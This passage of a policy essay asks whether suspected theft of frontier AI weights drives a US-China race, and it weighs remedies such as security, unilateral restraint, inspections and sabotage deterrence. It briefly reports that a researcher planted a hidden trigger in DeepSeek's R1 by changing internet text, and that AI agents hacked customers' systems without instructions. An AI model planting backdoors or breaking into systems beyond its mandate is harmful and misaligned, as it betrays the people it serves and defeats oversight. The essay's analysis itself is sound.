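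The evidence that weights have been stolen is much weaker. Mahmood cites a report in which employees of American AI companies said they believed that states regularly steal frontier weights. This is some evidence, since employees know how good the security is, but it is second-hand and anonymous, and the employees may, like outsiders, be inferring theft from weak defences.

Some of Mahmood's other evidence fits the spiral model better than it fits his own account. He treats the confiscation of DeepSeek researchers' passports as a way to slow American progress by hoarding talent. Chinese officials have reason to fear American spying and could just as well see it as protection against that. In the only case he describes of tampering with a released model, a Western researcher planted a hidden trigger in DeepSeek's R1 by changing text on the internet. Mahmood infers that Chinese agents could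 do worse to American models, but a Chinese reader might worry about American agents tampering with DeepSeek.

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, already uses AI for repression and hacking, and would use better models for more of both. Anthropic calls distillation industrial espionage and wants tighter controls on chips and model access, which it thinks could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It believes that safety talks with China would go best with such a lead, and that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and with less testing.

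Much of this argument would hold even if China were not greedy. A government that wanted only to stay in power at home could still use AI to suppress its own citizens, and Anthropic would still object to that government setting the rules for the technology. The two sides would have a real conflict of values, which reassurance about security could not remove.

The lead Anthropic recommends would also look threatening to China. In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the American advantage keeps growing, deters Chinese aggression and gives the United States leverage over China on trade as well as AI. Glaser describes a similar problem with the Obama administration's decision to move more forces to East Asia. China thought the forces already there were enough for their stated purpose, so it took the additions as a sign of hostility. Likewise, China might see a three-month lead as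 a margin for safety work but a two-year lead as a bid for dominance.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, dispute that China is in such a race. They find little public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and note that neither country has yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They fear that American talk of a race may provoke China into starting one. Much of that talk comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that favour them. Anthropic has such an interest because it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, though its claims could still be right.

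Mahmood's own figures partly support Rendall and colleagues. All Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google, and their chips are spread across dozens of companies and universities. A state determined to reach superintelligence first would probably pool its chips. Mahmood thinks China may do so eventually, but describes only early steps.

China's published plans also put more weight on using AI than on being first to superintelligence. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), China's March 2026 five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and the government wants AI in use across 90% of the economy by 2030. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that foreigners could use AI to manipulate Chinese public opinion and threaten the political system. These are the concerns of a government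 worried about its own survival. But wide adoption would also increase China's economic and military power, and Anthropic lists it among the areas where the two countries compete.

In November 2026, after Rendall and colleagues had published, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the journal did not call for a slowdown, and that leaders of Chinese AI companies now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) wants its next model to train itself entirely. This weakens the claim that nobody in China is aiming for very powerful AI, though the state may not share the companies' ambitions.

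### Words, deeds and what would settle it

Official statements are poor evidence of intentions. China's foreign ministry called on all parties to "seek consensus" on AI after the September 2026 summit with the United States (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), but a greedy government would readily do the same.

Scholars of China disagree about how far this objection applies. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, studied 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and concluded that China has limited, long-standing aims and cares mostly about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, replied that their data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had argued that these statements at least show what China wants its own people to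 believe, but a government may not believe what it tells its people.

Anyone who treats official statements as good evidence should apply the same test to both countries. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's stated aim of global dominance in AI. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. An official in Beijing reading this has more explicit evidence of American greed than Americans have of Chinese greed. Accusations of theft also come from both sides. In August 2026, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* accused the United States of distilling Chinese models while blaming China for distillation.

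Evidence helps an observer tell whether China is greedy or frightened only if it is much more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that China is greedy. If a greedy China would make a peaceful statement 90% of the time and a frightened one 95%, hearing the statement lowers the estimate only to 49%. A proven theft of weights might also reveal little about motives. If a greedy China had an 80% chance of attempting one and a frightened China 60%, the proof would raise the estimate from 50% to 57%. Foreign inspections of its largest data centres would be hard for China to accept, and harder if it had something to hide. If a greedy China had a 10% chance of accepting them and a frightened China 50%, acceptance would lower the estimate from 50% to 17%.

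China's response to changes in the pace of American development would also be evidence of its motives. If China mainly fears the United States, its spying and spending should grow after American companies speed up and ease when they slow down. If it wants dominance, it should use an American slowdown to catch up. This would be hard to test because American companies have rarely slowed down, and Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep going. A state that slowed down after gaining the lead would provide better evidence, but China hasn't had the lead.

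Signs of a secret, centralised programme would show that China was racing but not why, since a frightened state might start the same programme as a greedy one. Knowing what Chinese leaders say to one another would help more. Gordievsky gave the British this kind of insight into the KGB in the early 1980s. Mahmood asks for a formal US intelligence estimate that would cover Chinese leaders' intentions, so even he seems to regard the question as open.

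### Companies raced before they suspected theft

The comparison with an arms race may be misleading whatever China wants. AI companies were already competing for customers, investors and staff before they worried much about stolen weights, and they would probably keep racing even if they learned that nobody had stolen them.

Suspicion can still add to the effort that profit drives. In Richardson's equation, profit acts like the standing grievance, *g*. In the earlier example, more fear increased effort fourfold, from 0.5 to 2. If profit raises *g* from 0.1 to 0.4, the same rise in fear increases effort from 2 to 8, also fourfold. But the equation sets no limit on effort, whereas a company that already spends all the money it can raise on chips can't respond to a presumed theft by buying more. It can still move staff and chips from safety work to development, and that shift could cause most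 of the harm from suspicion.

Suspicion may matter more to governments than to companies, since governments do not build models for profit. A government that had left its companies alone might subsidise them, relax their safety rules or take over their work if it came to believe a hostile state had their models.

### Rivals with a court above them

Jervis begins his account of the security dilemma with the lack of an international sovereign. Two American companies do have a sovereign, which can punish theft and hold both to the same safety rules. Rendall and colleagues observe that such regulation is much harder between states.

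American companies have other ties that hostile states usually lack. Researchers move between the companies and take ideas with them, so each company knows roughly what the others are doing. Google competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it. Anthropic wants American developers to share information about attempts to distil their models, which suggests that it doesn't see its domestic rivals as the main threat.

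These ties are weak protection against a foreign state. American courts could convict Ding because he was in the United States, but they could do little to retrieve secrets that had already reached China.

Companies may also fear theft too little. Mahmood argues that when a foreign state steals a model, much of the harm falls on national security rather than on the company, so companies have too little reason to pay for protection. Theories of the security dilemma usually assume instead that a state suffers all the harm from its own weakness and tends to overreact. The first link may therefore be weak while companies make the decisions and much stronger once their government does.

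### A missile that the other side can copy

The theft of a model may alarm its victim more than an ordinary arms build-up would. A state that builds missiles becomes stronger, but one that steals a model also takes away the owner's lead. Suppose one developer's capability is 100 and its rival's is 60. If the rival adds 20 through its own work, the gap shrinks from 40 to 20. If it copies the developer's model and can run it, the gap disappears, and the rival saves most of the cost of training.

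But building more, the usual response to a rival's build-up, works less well after a theft. The Soviet Union did not get any of the Minuteman missiles the United States built, whereas a developer whose security is still weak may have its next model stolen too. This weakens the case for hurrying, especially against a hostile rival, which would do more harm with the copy.

The danger of accidents also gives AI rivals a common interest, whereas the deterrence model assumes they have few. Rendall and colleagues argue that advanced AI could escape its makers' control and harm both sides, whoever built it. Even a state that wanted to dominate the world would lose if its own AI took over. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while it was still trying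 to deter the Soviets.

### Which links survive?

The four links depend on the rival's motives to different degrees.

| Link | If one side is greedy | If both want only safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presumed theft leads to faster development | Holds if the victim trusts its new security, and hurrying may be the right choice | Holds if each doubts the other's motives or restraint |
| Faster development makes spying more valuable | Holds | Holds |
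| More valuable spying deepens suspicion | Holds, but the suspicion is largely correct | Holds, and each side tends to mistake fear for hostility |
| Suspicion makes each side readier to presume theft | Holds, but the victim is often right | Holds, and can continue without any theft |

The second link holds in every case because the value of a copy depends on the thief's chips and how far behind the thief is. A greedy state and a frightened one would both find a better model more useful.

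The first link is the most sensitive to the rival's greed. In the earlier calculation, a developer that had lost its last model and saw an 80% chance of losing the next held back, because hurrying would gain it 6 and lose it 10. If losing to this particular rival were bad enough to double the difference between winning and losing from 100 to 200, the gain would be 12, and the developer should hurry. But it would then be racing to build a model it expected a hostile state to copy. Leaving a model badly guarded is the concession that most directly rewards a thief, so even a firm believer in deterrence has reason to put security before speed.

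If the rival is greedy and feels secure, there is hardly a loop, because the rival steals and races for its own reasons and the victim's restraint would not stop it. The victim's haste still gives the rival better models to steal, but the victim's suspicion is mostly a response to real thefts. If both sides want only safety, mistakes alone can drive all four links, and good information about either side's motives could weaken three of them. If the rival is both greedy and frightened, part of the loop would continue whatever the victim did, but the victim could still make it worse.

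## What could break the loop

The loop would break if one of its links failed reliably, even if the rivals still distrusted and spied on each other. Better security mainly weakens the last link, because a developer that would notice a theft has less reason to presume one. Public restraint, inspections, talks and threats mainly weaken the first link, because they can give a developer a reason not to respond to suspicion by speeding up. Each remedy has a serious drawback, and some interfere with each other.

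### Security that lets suspicion lapse

A developer can take reassurance from clean logs only if its alarms are good and it knows how good they are. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank security improvements by importance and by value. A common standard for the most demanding *red-teaming* (hired attacks on a company's own systems) ranks second for value. It is intended to bring testers closer to the skill of a state's hackers.

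Both lists include sharing threat intelligence and incident reports. An intelligence service may learn of a theft from inside the thief's organisation even if the victim's own alarms missed it. Suppose a developer's alarms catch only 20% of thefts, but it knows that its government would discover 60% by other means and tell it. If neither the alarms nor the government reported a theft, the developer could lower a 30% estimate of theft to about 12%, compared with 26% if it had only its alarms to go on. This works only if the developer believes that its government would tell it, and governments often keep breaches secret.

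Other priorities protect the weights themselves. They include confidential computing, the hardware encryption that Brundage discusses, and a tamper-proof module to hold the weights. Gekker and two colleagues work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments, so they could profit from some of these recommendations. They disclose this, and the rankings came from the people they consulted.

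None of these measures can undo an earlier theft, but a stolen copy soon goes out of date. A developer that trusts its new defences can therefore eventually stop acting on the assumption that its models have been stolen, though it must still account for any research the thief did with the copy in the meantime.

### Protection that makes a lead last

Guarding weights harms nobody, but it can frighten a rival that was counting on stealing them. Suppose a rival is 12 months behind. Copying the leader's next model would leave it 2 months behind, and it thinks it has an 80% chance of succeeding, so its expected gap is 4 months. If new defences cut that chance to 10%, the expected gap grows to 11 months, although the leader has built nothing new.

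The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missile defence. A country that could stop its enemy's missiles could attack without fear of retaliation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each agreed to leave most of its territory undefended against missiles.

A company at RAND's security level 3 is in a comparable position today, because it can stop most criminals but not the most capable states. Promising to stay at that level would be unwise. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI helps attackers find weaknesses and operate on a larger scale, so criminals may soon be able to do what only states can do now.

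Better security is the safest first response to a presumed theft, but how much it alarms the rival depends on what the rival thinks the leader will do with its lead. A rival that fears only lost sales can probably tolerate a gap of 11 months, while one that fears dominance may consider the desperate measures that Katzke and Futerman describe. A developer can reduce this fear by announcing limits on its own development while it improves its security. Its government could also advise the rival on guarding weights, as the United States did with permissive action links for nuclear weapons, but the advice would make Chinese laboratories harder for American spies to watch.

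### Concessions that a cheat would not make

Better security doesn't show rivals whether a developer intends to race. Promises don't either, because a developer that planned to race would make them too. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that rivals make small concessions instead.

Under Osgood's plan, one side announces a modest concession, invites the other to make one of its own choosing, and carries out its concession on schedule whatever the other does. The concession should be easy to check and should not weaken the side's ability to defend itself. If the other side responds in kind, the first side makes a larger concession next. If the other side takes advantage, the first side responds firmly to that move and then returns to the plan.

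President Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963 is the usual example. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones. Kennedy's gesture may not have been the only cause, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides and they had been discussing a test ban for years. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections for them, whereas instruments could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away. A training run inside a data centre is more like an underground test because it is hard to verify from a distance.

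In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains when a concession should change a rival's mind. He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate than exploit the other side's cooperation. A concession shows trustworthiness only if it is risky enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but a trustworthy one still would. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those forces.

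A simplified version of Kydd's model shows roughly how large the first step has to be. As before, joint restraint is worth 3, joint racing 1 and holding back alone 0. Racing alone is worth 2 to a developer that wants only safety and 4 to a greedy one. The two sides now play twice, with part of the stakes in the first round and the rest in the second. If either side races in the first round, both race in the second. A greedy developer may therefore hold back in the first round to deceive its rival, then race in the second. The table shows what share of the stakes the first round must contain to prevent this while keeping a developer that wants only safety willing to hold back.

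| Chance that the rival wants only safety | A greedy developer won't fake restraint if the first round holds more than | A safety-seeking developer will take the risk if it holds less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 38% of the stakes | 40% of the stakes |
| 40% | 55% | 80% |
| 60% | 64% | No limit |

If the game had only one round, a 40% chance would be too low and both sides would race. Two rounds allow two safety-seeking developers to identify each other, but only if more than half of the stakes are in the first round. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that Osgood's small first steps would be weak proof of good intentions. A small step might still be worthwhile if it led to larger ones.

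### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company mainly wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. He adds that no incident, nor any credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment and other projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model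 pretraining to January*).

Anthropic worried about the theft of its next model and slowed down to guard it, which is the opposite of what the first link predicts. But it did not say that it presumed a past theft. If it does presume one, the earlier calculation suggests that it might speed up once it trusts its new defences.

As a signal to China, the delay breaks several of Osgood's rules. Amodei announced it after it had begun, and he did not invite Chinese developers to do the same. Outsiders also could not check it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved its chips to later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. That may reassure Americans, but a Chinese official has little reason to rely on whistleblowers at Anthropic.

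There is also disagreement about how much the delay mattered. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower figure from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is far below six weeks because Anthropic's other research continued, so the company can presumably begin the run in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

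The six-week delay is between 12% and 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead, while 2 to 3 days is about 1%. If the lead over China is a fair measure of the stakes, neither is close to the first step the simplified model calls for. The delay is a stronger signal to OpenAI, because it would be about half of a three-month lead.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Shares can rise for many reasons, but if markets reward a company for announcing a delay, an untrustworthy company will want to announce one too. A third reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that the delay had become feasible because American companies had made distillation harder and Chinese companies were falling behind. A developer that is pulling ahead gives up less by waiting,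 so its restraint reveals less about its motives.

The same announcement included a measure that may slow Anthropic down more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that if this rule stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about 2 weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would postpone the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

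A waiting period does not bind a thief, though. Someone who copied a model on the day Anthropic finished it could start using it for research up to 90 days before Anthropic did. The rule would therefore make new models more attractive to steal, which would strengthen the second link unless the company could protect them. That is a good reason to improve security first, as Anthropic is trying to do.

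Restraint may spread among American companies without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's strategy also encourages its competitors to race to superintelligence. The recruiting effect probably has little influence on Chinese companies, which mostly hire from a different pool.

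### The case for an international deal

Lifland thinks the risk from superintelligence would become very small only after many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

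A pause of this kind would be a much more convincing signal than a six-week delay, because a government that wanted dominance would be unlikely to give up its lead. But losing that lead is also the main objection to a pause. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Presumed theft strengthens this objection, since a rival that already had the latest American models could use the pause to overtake the United States. It also makes the fallback plan of going as slowly as possible without losing harder to follow, because the United States would need to know roughly how close China is.

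### What could inspectors show a rival?

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its own employees. These *embedded evaluators* would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

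An evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm that the company had not started the delayed run early and was observing the 14-day wait, but a rival would have to trust the evaluator. METR is an American organisation, and Anthropic has already redacted important evidence from one of its published assessments. China would want to choose its own inspectors, but they would have the employee-like access that a Chinese spy would want. Soviet leaders similarly objected to inspections to detect underground nuclear tests because they regarded the inspections as a cover for espionage.

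Checks on computing power would require less access. Satellites can usually find the data centres that are large enough for a leading model's training run. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to find out what the chips are doing:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a log of how it trained each model.
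3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that their records match the logs. They can also repeat a short stretch of the training to test whether a log is genuine.

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. If the country instead uses 16 chips to run a stolen model, the same check has only about a 5% chance of finding one. A copy stored on a disk uses no chips, and the country might run it on undeclared chips.

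Inspectors could not rule out that a rival had stolen a model, but they could limit what it does with a stolen copy. They would probably miss a few copies used for hacking, but using thousands for research would require large data centres, which they could watch. Research is where a thief would gain a lasting advantage, so limiting it could give a developer less reason to hurry, even if it still assumed its model had been stolen.

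Proposals differ on which limits rivals should agree to. Lifland's group favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, while Amodei is more interested in blocking models whose abilities exceed their safety and security measures. Inspectors from rival countries could count chips more easily than they could agree on whether a model was safe. The main objection to a cap is that a state might build a secret data centre. Partial monitoring may also do harm, since Fudenberg and Koh found that getting news about a rival moderately faster can end a truce between firms that distrust each other.

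### The talks of autumn 2026

So far the United States and China have agreed on much less than this. After a three-day summit in Washington in late September, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

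The channel might weaken the third link by preventing one kind of misunderstanding. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their AI agents hacked into customers' systems without instructions to do so. If an American agent got into a Chinese laboratory's network this way, the laboratory would probably assume that someone had sent it to steal or sabotage a model. A prompt explanation through the channel could help. But a government caught spying would give the same explanation, so the American company might have to hand over logs of what the agent had done. It would be reluctant to if the logs revealed how its systems worked.

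President Trump ruled out closer cooperation almost immediately. On 26 September he rejected calls to slow AI development and said the United States was "leading China by a lot". He added that when you are leading, "you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

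Taken literally, these remarks imply that Trump would rather race alone than accept joint restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But politicians often talk this way before they negotiate. The remarks also suggest that he doesn't assume a theft, since he would be less likely to boast of a large lead if he believed that China had copied the best American models. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead, arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

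On the day of Trump's second statement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that relies on the companies to police themselves. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only a start. No Chinese company signed it. The accord could still help reassure China if the evaluators published detailed findings, but a voluntary promise among American companies is weak evidence of what their government intends.

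Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They remained far apart, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This agreement could make a crisis less dangerous, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI or how much either spies.

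*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued despite the warm tone of the talks. The American rule against supplying Chinese companies with computing power through overseas data centres took effect on the day the leaders met. Chinese officials trying to judge American intentions could compare this detailed rule, already in force, with a vague promise of guardrails.

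### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their system of deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Under it, rivals sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, by means ranging from secretly degrading a training run to attacking a data centre. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. If the threat works, it weakens the first link much as expected copying does.

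Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside them.

A rival can carry out the threat sensibly only if it can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary new model. To do so, it has to spy on the other's laboratories, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and a laboratory that discovers the spy will probably assume a theft. MAIM therefore weakens the first link in the loop by relying on the spying that drives the third and fourth.

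Developers who expected covert sabotage might presume it as well as theft. Large training runs can fail because of faulty chips or mistakes in the code, and a laboratory might blame its rival for such a failure. If it retaliated, the rival would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

States might not carry out such threats against an equal. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built their weapons. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could retaliate much less than China or the United States could.

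In their ranking by importance, Gekker and colleagues put a different kind of deterrence first: a national strategy to discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. This strategy threatens the thief, and it depends heavily on detection. If a stolen model is worth 100 to a thief and victims detect 20% of thefts, the penalty has to be more than 500 to deter the theft. If they detect 90%, a penalty of about 111 is enough. A government would also have to avoid punishing a rival on presumption alone, because a rival that expected the same sanctions whether or not it stole anything would have no reason to refrain.

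These two kinds of deterrence conflict. Gekker and colleagues want states to give up sabotage as well as theft, but MAIM depends on each superpower's ability to disrupt the other's projects. A government that fully protected its data centres would remove the threat that is supposed to restrain it, so its rival might act before the protection was complete. Inspectors could do some of the watching that MAIM leaves to spies, but what they learned about a data centre would also help anyone planning to sabotage it.
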